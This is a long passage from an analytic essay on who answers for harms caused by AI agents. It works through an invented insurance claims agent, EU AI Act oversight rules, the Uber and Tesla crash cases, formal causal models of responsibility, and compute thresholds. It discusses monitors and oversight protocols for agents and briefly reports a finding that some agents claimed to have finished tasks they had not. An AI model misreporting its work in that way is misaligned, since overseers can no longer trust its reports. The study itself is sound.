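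Tracing concerns a person's understanding, but how the system is set up determines whether she can acquire it. The developer's engineers know that the agent gets one denial in twenty wrong, but they may not know about the quota. The manager set the quota but may never have asked about the error rate. The employee knows how little time she has but may never learn which denials were wrong. Each understands part of the system, but tracing requires one person to understand enough of it to foresee what it will do to patients.

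Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. The system should have an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate. People and the AI should understand the task and each other in compatible ways. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The researchers produced this list through structured brainstorming across several disciplines, so it is a proposal that still needs testing.

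The most useful requirement for judging an overseer is that responsibility should match ability and authority. The employee has the authority to reject any of the 600 recommendations, but she can examine only a few properly. By this standard, she should carry little of the responsibility for the denial that injured the patient, and her manager, who could have hired a second reviewer, should carry more.

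### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, says that providers, roughly the Act's word for developers, must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

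- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

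*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains that the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design systems so that oversight is possible, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign it to people with the necessary skills and competence. The insurance case shows how oversight can fail under this division. A developer could supply an agent with a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the insurer could then assign one well-trained employee to review 600 recommendations a day. A regulator might well decide that this was not effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision.

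Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

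Even then, the Act might not protect the patient. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the insurance category in Annex III covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Another law firm, William Fry, reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as excluding systems that insurers use only to manage claims. If the final guidelines also exclude them, an insurer could need a competent overseer for the software that sets a patient's premium but not for the agent that refuses his treatment.

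### Overseers who cannot oversee

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green found two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, partly because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, as a result, the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors.

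The insurer could satisfy the first two kinds of policy without changing anything. The employee signs every denial, so the agent never decides alone, and she may override it at any time. But 570 of the 600 recommendations are correct, so if she approved all of them without reading any, she would be right 95% of the time. On an ordinary day, she would see little sign that she had stopped paying attention. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that people find monitoring the hardest part of supervision to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar.

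Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review and approve its case. An insurer could gather such evidence cheaply by slipping known errors into the day's recommendations and counting how many the employee catches. If she caught only two out of thirty, the insurer would have little reason to keep calling her a safeguard.

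This proposal treats the quality of oversight as a measurable property of the whole arrangement, although its purpose is to make officials justify their choices. Green's review concerns governments, so applying it to a private insurer requires some caution. Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly under present conditions also does not establish how well they would do with more time and better feedback.

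An overseer who prevents few errors may still be useful to the company that employs her. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

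One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments, and they stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but they had little practice at this kind of flying, largely because the automation usually did it, and the automation returned control to them when flying had become difficult.

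Elish says that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident as well as by design. The employee can be blamed even if nobody at the insurer planned it, because her name appears on every denial and, as Reason's system approach to error would predict, the manager's staffing decisions are harder to see.

### What happens when the volume grows

Even a conscientious overseer has limited time. The accountability lag, as the Stanford Law School essay uses the term, arises because one more AI decision may require almost no resources, while examining a disputed decision always requires someone's attention. As an organisation uses AI more, the same reviewer tends to stay formally in place but lose the practical capacity to review.

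The essay's example is the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a claim-review system to refuse many claims at once, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Patients received vague letters and had to appeal if they disagreed. At that speed, the employee in the invented case would finish her 600 denials in twelve minutes.

The table shows what happens if the invented insurer expands its use of the agent and the error rate stays the same.

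| Denials recommended per day | Reviewers | Time for each | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 48 seconds | 30 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 4.8 seconds | 300 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 48 seconds | 300 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 8 minutes | 300 |

The essay proposes a measure called accountability elasticity, the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct errors grows with the system's capacity to act. One can estimate it by asking, if use of the system increased a hundredfold, who would review the extra decisions, who could stop the system, and who would answer to the people affected.

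This is a good question to ask before an expansion, but elasticity measures growth, not whether the starting level was adequate. An insurer that hired ten times as many reviewers to handle ten times as many denials would have kept pace, but each reviewer would still have only 48 seconds per denial.

Speed alone doesn't prove that a review was careless, either. If a policy never covers a certain cosmetic procedure, a doctor might reasonably spend an hour checking the rule and then a second on each claim it plainly excludes. But the 1.2 seconds would be damning if each decision required medical judgement about the patient.

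### Two crashes and two different answers

Driving offers the clearest cases of human oversight, because investigators and courts have examined what both the person and the machine did. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the company's safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

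In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled when its own software was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. The board concluded that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and had done too little about complacency among operators supervising automation.

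Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. Watching the road was her job, and unlike the insurance employee she could have done it at that moment, so she had some control. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and had removed the colleague who might have noticed she was distracted. The criminal case dealt with her lapse, while the people who made those decisions faced no charges. If responsibility should match ability and authority, that outcome is lopsided even though Vasquez was at fault.

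A civil case in Florida ended differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

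McGee admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and he settled separately with the plaintiffs. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* nevertheless found in August 2025 that Tesla bore significant responsibility because its technology had failed (Fortune, 2025). According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped enable the driver's inattention.

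The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, Tesla must pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. More than four-fifths of the total is punishment for Tesla's conduct. The jurors judged the company by examining the properties of the product it had sold.

Tesla maintains that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, which represents American businesses, filed a brief in July 2026 urging the court to throw out the verdict. It objects to the size of the punitive damages and to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to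 adopt features that are not industry standard.

In both crashes, the person who was supposed to be watching was distracted by a phone. The results differed in large part because of the type of case and the parties involved. The Arizona criminal court had to decide what one defendant had done, while the Florida jury could divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. Because the driver had already settled, the manufacturer was the party left to defend itself at trial. According to Fortune, many similar cases against Tesla had been dismissed or settled before trial, so one large verdict is a poor guide to what usually happens.

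### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the machine less than the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver operated the car, and a secondary driver could override the primary one. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

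When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that the public would react too weakly to faults in automated cars. If so, leaving safety standards to juries could give manufacturers too little reason to fix their cars, so the researchers suggested that national legislation might be needed instead.

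In the insurance case, the agent recommends a wrong denial and the employee fails to stop it, so both make a mistake. If people judged this case as Awad's participants judged the cars, they would play down the agent's error and focus on the employee's. Adding a reviewer would then shift some blame away from the insurer's software, even if the reviewer never caught an error. This extrapolates from driving to paperwork and may not hold for every kind of oversight.

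The Florida verdict fits the experiments in that jurors held the driver mainly responsible. But they also punished the manufacturer heavily after hearing evidence about how it designed and introduced the technology. Participants in the experiments read short descriptions and could not question anybody. A forum that asks who designed the overseer's task may judge differently from people who are told only that two drivers made mistakes.

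### Making oversight real

Defenders of human oversight can say that the insurer could remedy these failures by providing the time and feedback that the employee lacks. But extra reviewers cost money, and the insurer presumably bought the agent to save on salaries.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes this as a general dilemma. If a person approves every step an agent takes, the agent loses the autonomy that made it worth using, but if they review only overall patterns afterwards, some of the harm has already happened. The paper proposes doing much of the oversight before the agent acts and keeping live intervention for cases identified in advance. It draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. People are worst at monitoring, so they should put more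 effort into planning, teaching and learning.

The supervisor writes what the paper calls a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the claims agent, the head of claims might write something like this:

- **Purposes.** Pay for treatment that the policy covers and refuse only what it excludes.
- **Authorisation boundaries.** Read files and draft denials, but never refuse emergency treatment.
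- **Considerations.** Delaying a treatment usually harms the patient more than delaying a refusal harms the insurer.
- **Escalation triggers.** Pass the claim to a person if the exclusion is ambiguous or a doctor has marked the treatment as urgent.

Suppose the triggers send 60 of the 600 recommended denials to the employee. She now has eight minutes for each without extra staff, but nobody reads the other 540 before they go out. If the triggers are no better than chance at picking out errors, she will see about three of the thirty wrong denials, and the other 27 will reach patients unchecked. If the triggers pick out 25 of the thirty, she has a real chance of stopping most of the harm. Whether this is better than spending 48 seconds on every claim therefore depends on how well the triggers pick out errors, and the head of claims would have to check a sample of the other 540 to measure that.

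Reviewing many decisions together can also reveal problems that reviewing them one at a time would not. In the paper's example, a research leader has an AI secretary that declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares a great deal about mentoring and would never have approved this pattern, but she had not thought to write that down. Once she sees the pattern, she revises the agenda. In the paper's account, supervisors repeat this cycle for as long as they use the agent. The insurer might discover in the same way that its agent refuses one treatment far more often than others. Even ten reviewers with eight minutes per claim could miss this if each saw only individual files.

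This kind of human oversight depends on traceability and other system properties that the developer has to provide. The software must let the supervisor express reasons and exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. The records must show how the agent's actions relate to those reasons, in a form and quantity that a person can read. Changes to the agenda must take effect soon enough to influence what the agent does next.

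The paper also uses the agenda to work out who should answer for a failure. If the head of claims wrote a careless agenda or never read the records, she is at fault. If she did her part well but the software could not carry out her instructions, the developer must answer for it. Both may owe a full account of the same harm, because the paper rejects the idea that more responsibility for one person means less for another. The Florida jury had to divide damages into percentages and assigned Tesla a third, but Tesla could still owe a full explanation.

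Agendas and inspection records could easily become a more elaborate version of the employee's signature. The paper acknowledges this danger and says its requirements make an illusion of control easier to recognise but cannot prevent one. It treats the supervisor's time and attention as non-negotiable. It says people should postpone using a high-risk agent if this kind of oversight is necessary and they cannot make it work. It also expresses doubt that current agents meet its requirements, partly because Shapira and colleagues found that some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

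The proposal is a philosophical account, and the paper leaves practical questions to future experiments, including how many records a person can inspect before losing concentration. The paper also assumes a single human supervisor and says that applying the proposal to an institution would take further work. This limitation matters for the insurer, where the head of claims does not set her own budget. The paper notes that a supervisor's agenda will partly reproduce constraints set by superiors. If the directors tell her to cut payments by a tenth, the agent's instructions will probably reflect their order, and the directors should have to answer for the denials that follow.

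## Calculating responsibility from a causal model

The directors, the head of claims, the employee and the developer may all have contributed to the denial that injured the patient, and a forum will want to know how much each mattered. Some computer scientists propose calculating this. They describe the arrangement as a set of equations, change one person's conduct in the equations and check whether the harm still occurs. This is the most technical form of the case for system properties, because it derives a person's responsibility from a model of the system.

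### One equation for the harm

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Some variables are exogenous, which means that their values come from outside the model and it does not try to explain them. The equations determine the rest. A small model of one insurance claim needs three variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

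- A: the agent wrongly recommends a denial.
- E: the employee approves the recommendation.
- H: the patient loses treatment that his policy covers.

The equation for the harm is H = A × E, so the patient loses his treatment only if the agent errs and the employee approves. Both did, so H was 1. To find out whether her approval made a difference, we set E to 0, leave A at 1 and get H = 0. Lawyers call this the but-for test, since the harm would not have happened but for her approval. The agent's recommendation passes the same test.

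The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the insurer changes its procedure so that it refuses a claim if either the agent or the employee objects, and both wrongly object to the same claim. If we remove either objection, the insurer still refuses the claim because of the other, so by the but-for test neither the agent nor the employee caused the harm.

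### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern address this in *Responsibility and Blame* by using a definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. A factor is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, which can include changes to other factors. Further conditions rule out contingencies that would make almost anything a cause. The employee's objection is a cause because it would have been decisive if the agent had recommended payment.

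A factor's degree of responsibility measures how far the actual situation was from one in which that factor was decisive. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor alone decided the outcome. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

Their main example is a vote among eleven people. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

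| Case | Other changes required (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A winning voter, 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A winning voter, 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Agent and employee, if the harm required both errors | 0 | 1 each |
| Agent and employee, if either error sufficed | 1 | 1/2 each |

The degrees are not shares of a fixed total. In the 6 to 5 vote, they add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the degree always lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability. The jury in the Florida Tesla case had to divide responsibility into percentages, so it could not have used these numbers directly. But nobody can lower their own degree just by pointing to someone else whose error was also necessary.

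The formula gives some sensible results for groups. Suppose two reviewers check each denial and either can stop it. If both spot an error, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for saving the patient's treatment, because the other would have saved it anyway. If both miss it, each has a degree of 1 for the harm. Adding a second safeguard therefore does not reduce anyone's responsibility for failing.

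But the degree of responsibility depends on the rules people work under. Suppose the insurer appoints forty reviewers and overturns a denial only if all forty object. If they all approve a wrong denial, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/40, because the other 39 would have had to object before one person's objection made a difference. This figure correctly reflects that no reviewer could have helped the patient alone, but it doesn't identify who wrote the rule unless the model includes that person.

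### Blame and what people knew

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes knowledge of all the relevant facts. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that this omits what the person knew, which is important to blame. In her example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

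The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting. One lists the situations she thought possible, multiplies her degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose the employee approves a denial without reading the file and knows that one recommendation in twenty is wrong. If this one is wrong, her approval has degree 1 for the patient's loss of covered treatment. If it is right, there is no such loss and her degree is 0. Her degree of blame is

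(1/20 × 1) + (19/20 × 0) = 1/20, or 0.05.

If the developer had told her that only one recommendation in a thousand was wrong, the figure would be 0.001. A forum therefore has to decide whose estimate to use. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the side effect, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. A lawyer might argue that the side effect is well documented in the medical literature, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Judged by the beliefs he should have had, his degree of blame is high. The insurance manager who never asked for the agent's error rate is in much the same position. The formula works equally well with either set of beliefs.

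The degree of blame depends just as much on how the outcome is described. The figure of 0.05 is for a single approval. If the outcome is that at least one patient wrongly loses treatment that day, and careful reading would have caught every error, then approving all 600 recommendations unread has a degree of blame close to 1. Himmelreich argues that a commander controls a kind of harm even if she doesn't control the particular one. In the causal model, this distinction is a choice between a variable for harm to a particular patient and a variable for harm to at least one patient.

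Both numbers leave out whether the employee could have done better, so an employee who had 48 seconds could get the same score as one who had eight minutes and never opened the file. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions from their definitions, though they say moral questions require both. By their definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether his decision was wrong would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

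### Comparing definitions of accountability

In both versions of the insurance case, the software has the same degree of responsibility as the employee. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, treat causation as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. In their method, only a natural or legal person can be accountable, so they exclude the technical components. This exclusion comes from a human-centred principle that they apply to the result, not from the equations.

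They want definitions of accountability that are precise enough to compare, because computer scientists often build something and call it accountability without defining the term. They draw each definition as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and then check whether a system's causal graph contains the same pattern.

The political scientist Staffan Lindberg defines accountability as requiring an agent whose action causes an effect, often through an intermediate mechanism, and someone entitled to demand an account of it. Bovens's definition produces the same causal graph. Kacianka and Pretschner read Bovens as expecting regular reports and Lindberg as expecting an account on demand, which suits a car better because crashes are rare. A psychological definition, felt accountability, requires only that people believe someone may evaluate them, so a tax agency could achieve it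 by announcing random audits without auditing anyone.

Businesses often use a fourth scheme, RACI, which names who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, who is consulted and who is informed. Its graph has an arrow from the accountable person to the person who does the work. In the insurance case, a model containing only the employee, her approval and the harm could satisfy Lindberg's pattern but not RACI, which would also require the manager.

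Kacianka and Pretschner apply the method to the Uber crash in Tempe, using three simplified designs for the car. In the first, the safety driver can take over at any moment. In the second, her commands pass through the software, which can override them. In the third, she cannot influence the car. Under the first design, either she or Uber's software could have prevented the crash, so by Chockler and Halpern's formula each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Under the third, nothing she did could have changed the outcome, so she cannot be accountable for it. Uber had disabled the braking system that came with the Volvo, so only Uber can be accountable.

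That last design makes accountability clearest. Kacianka and Pretschner observe that a company might still prefer to keep a human in the loop, because then the machine can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable. A single arrow from the driver to the steering system in a causal graph can thus be enough to create Elish's moral crumple zone.

*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) sets a stricter test than causation. A person is responsible for a component only if she has information about it and can act to correct it. The insurance employee can correct a recommendation but has very little information about it. The manager could get the information and change the staffing.

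### Deciding what to record

A causal graph can also help engineers decide what a system should log. In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) consider a drone that crashes in bad weather that its pilot had no permission to fly in. To isolate the pilot's effect on the crash, they look for back-door paths, which are routes between the pilot and the crash that begin with an arrow pointing at the pilot. Such a path can make the pilot seem to have caused something that another factor caused.

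Their graph has one back-door path, which runs from the pilot through the weather, the legal visibility limit and the flight permission to the take-off. Arrows from the weather and the permission both point to the visibility limit, and a variable where two arrows meet blocks the path unless someone controls for it. They conclude that the drone's operators need to log only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash.

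This conclusion depends on the graph being correct, but the graph has no arrow from the weather to the crash, and a storm can bring down a drone whatever its pilot does. If that arrow were added, the weather would affect both the pilot's decision and the crash. An investigator would then need a record of the weather to separate its effect on the crash from that of the pilot's decision.

A forum may also need facts that don't affect the causal estimate. A court would first ask whether the pilot had permission, even though the answer may not help anyone calculate his effect on the crash. In the insurance case, the quota affects the harm only through the employee's approvals. An engineer measuring the effect of those approvals could therefore leave the quota out of the log, but a forum would want to know who set it.

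### Two proposals for AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 extend these calculations to AI agents, whose parts may come from several companies. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure a party's causal contribution as the difference between the probability of the harm given what happened and its probability if that party's relevant decisions had been neutral.

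Suppose the employee misses four in five wrong denials when she spends 48 seconds on each, and would miss one in five if she spent eight minutes. Since one recommendation in twenty is wrong, the chance that a denial she reviews is wrong and still goes out is 4% under the quota and 1% without it, so the manager's contribution is three percentage points.

Hu and colleagues assign responsibility in proportion to this contribution, but only for harms that a reasonably informed person in that role should have foreseen. Not knowing about a risk therefore doesn't excuse the manager if they could easily have asked. Hu and colleagues assign any responsibility that the individual parties do not account for to institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, that could have closed the gap but did not. The result is a three-way table of parties, harms and kinds of responsibility, such as legal, moral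 and professional. People have to choose how much weight to give each kind, and Hu and colleagues want those choices recorded so that others can contest them.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues test a much smaller claim, that monitors can predict from the early part of an AI agent's record whether the agent will fail. They trained monitors on four benchmarks, and the monitors did far better than chance. On web-browsing tasks, for example, an agent that went back to the homepage early had an estimated failure risk of 86%. However, going back may only be a symptom of an agent that is already lost, in which case preventing it would not help. Predicting a failure does not establish what caused it or how much each company contributed. Hu and colleagues rely on their own interpretation to link the warning signs to particular companies.

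Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, come closer to a working calculation. In their system, every AI agent, machine and human supervisor signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the record so that later tampering can be detected. After an accident, it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the rest by Chockler and Halpern's method, and re-runs the events without each supposed cause to check that the harm would have been less likely. It then checks whether each party breached a duty registered in advance. Du and Chen find a party culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

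They tested this on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems with planted faults. The error, measured as the total distance between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility, was 0.16 for the version of Audita that does not see the right answers and 0.59 for a language model that read the record and named a culprit. They also simulated factory incidents with structures taken from 42 public records of robot accidents. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language models blamed someone every time, even though they could answer "none".

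In another experiment, Du and Chen programmed a malicious participant to do harm only if an innocent one had sent a message. The innocent participant's message was therefore a but-for cause of the harm in all 600 incidents. Audita reported the innocent participant as involved but never as culpable, because it had breached no duty. A purely causal calculation could not have made that distinction.

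These results are good, but the correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. The tests show that Audita calculates responsibility as the theory defines it, but not that a court should accept the theory. Audita's checks are also exact only if someone can re-run the system identically. With models hosted by another company, the checks may give only statistical evidence that the harm would have been less likely without a suspected cause. On 184 existing records that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita identified the right culprit 41% of the time, no better than the language models' 41% to 51%. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or on software in commercial use.

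### The Accountability Horizon

Hu and colleagues give any leftover responsibility to institutions. Tibebu and Shemtaga ask whether individual participants could ever absorb all of it, and their theorem says that beyond a certain level of autonomy they cannot. They call this level the Accountability Horizon. They start from four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the people and AI agents in a system:

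- **Attributability.** Only those who causally affected the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only if the system contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In the insurer's original arrangement, the agent recommends, the employee approves, and the agent gets no feedback, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is. The employee and two agents would form such a loop if one agent screened claims, the other drafted the denials, the employee corrected the drafts, and the screening agent adapted to her corrections.

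Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They then take the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops. If it is 0.7, they argue, nobody in the loop can predict some of its outcomes with a probability above 0.3. The foreseeability bound then limits each of the three participants to 30% of the responsibility, so together they can take at most 90%, and 10% is left over.

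In general, the axioms conflict when autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of participants in the smallest loop. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. Audits can remove the contradiction only by making the AI agents more predictable, which lowers the agents' autonomy by this measure.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems, each with five people and five AI agents. Some responsibility was left over in every system above its threshold and in none below it. They say this verifies only that their model is internally consistent. The program calculated the remainder with the theorem's own formula, so this result was almost guaranteed. They leave measuring the autonomy of real systems to future research.

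### Which axiom to give up

A defender of human accountability will object that the theorem lets AI agents take shares of responsibility. But if only the employee can take a share, the total is at most her limit of 30%. The shares then fall short of 100% at any level of autonomy above zero, including levels below the threshold, so the defender cannot keep both the foreseeability bound and completeness.

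The foreseeability bound is the easier one to give up. We do not normally scale responsibility to the probability of harm. If a driver runs a red light at a 1% risk of hitting someone, and does hit someone, he isn't 1% responsible. He is responsible because he should have foreseen harm of that kind and avoided the risk. Strict liability drops the bound entirely, since a company may have to pay in full for a harm it could not have predicted.

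The cap on prediction is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little each participant can know about the others, but people can predict a frequent outcome without knowing much about anyone involved. The manager can be almost certain that the agents will wrongly refuse at least one claim today without knowing why they refuse particular claims. At best, the cap holds for narrowly described outcomes.

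Attributability causes trouble because the proof relies on outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop produces some of these outcomes, but their argument works only if no one outside supplies anything to the participants inside. The manager who connected the agents to the employee can change the employee's workload or switch the loop off. If the model includes him, he has a causal effect and can take a share of the responsibility.

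Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, as a jury must when it allocates damages. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility have no such limit, and neither does the duty to give an account. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate how the threshold changes if a forum has to assign only part of the responsibility. For a loop of three, it rises from about 0.67 to 0.83 if the forum has to assign only half. They also concede that the contradiction disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Bovens's simplest answer to the problem of many hands takes roughly this approach by holding the organisation itself to account.

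The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for a forum that wants to divide all the blame among individuals according to what each could have predicted. The theorem gives the insurer no reason to refuse the patient an explanation or compensation.

### Choices the equations leave open

The results of these calculations depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. But Suzy's degree returns to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the case in which Billy throws and misses, on the grounds that he never misses.

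In the insurance model, the manager has no degree of responsibility because he isn't in it. We could add a variable Q for his decision to use one reviewer, and an equation E = Q to represent that she approves the wrong denial only because of the quota. His degree of responsibility would then be 1. An insurer that commissioned the model could easily leave Q out without making a mathematical error.

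The modeller also needs some idea of normal conduct. Kacianka and Pretschner call someone responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened had that person acted normally. An experiment that Kacianka and colleagues describe suggests that ordinary people reason similarly. Participants read about gardeners whose employer had told them which fertiliser to use. One used the wrong kind and the plants died. When asked about the effect of the fertiliser, nearly all participants named the gardener who had disobeyed as the cause, but they did so less often if his mistake was an accident. For the insurance employee, normal conduct could mean skimming each file for 48 seconds, as any reviewer in her job would, in which case the harm would still have happened. It could also mean reading each file properly, which might have prevented the harm.

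Duties have to come from outside the model too. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of their incidents. If the insurer writes the register, the register may require the employee to check every denial without requiring the manager to give her the time to do so.

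## Duties that depend on a measured property of the model

Legislators can write the duties themselves, instead of leaving them to a company like the insurer, and can use a technical property of the model to determine who owes them. Under such a rule, every duty still falls on people and companies, but a developer whose model lacks the property owes less, so a badly chosen property can exempt people who should be accountable.

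The best-known property of this kind is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets one ten times higher, at 10^26. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

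### What the thresholds trigger

The table summarises the main duties. The California duties come from the text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation.

| Condition | Who owes the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | The model's provider | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
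| SB 53: a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "frontier developer" | Publish a report when releasing the model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53: the same, and the company had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A "large frontier developer" | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework and tell the state about risks from internal use |

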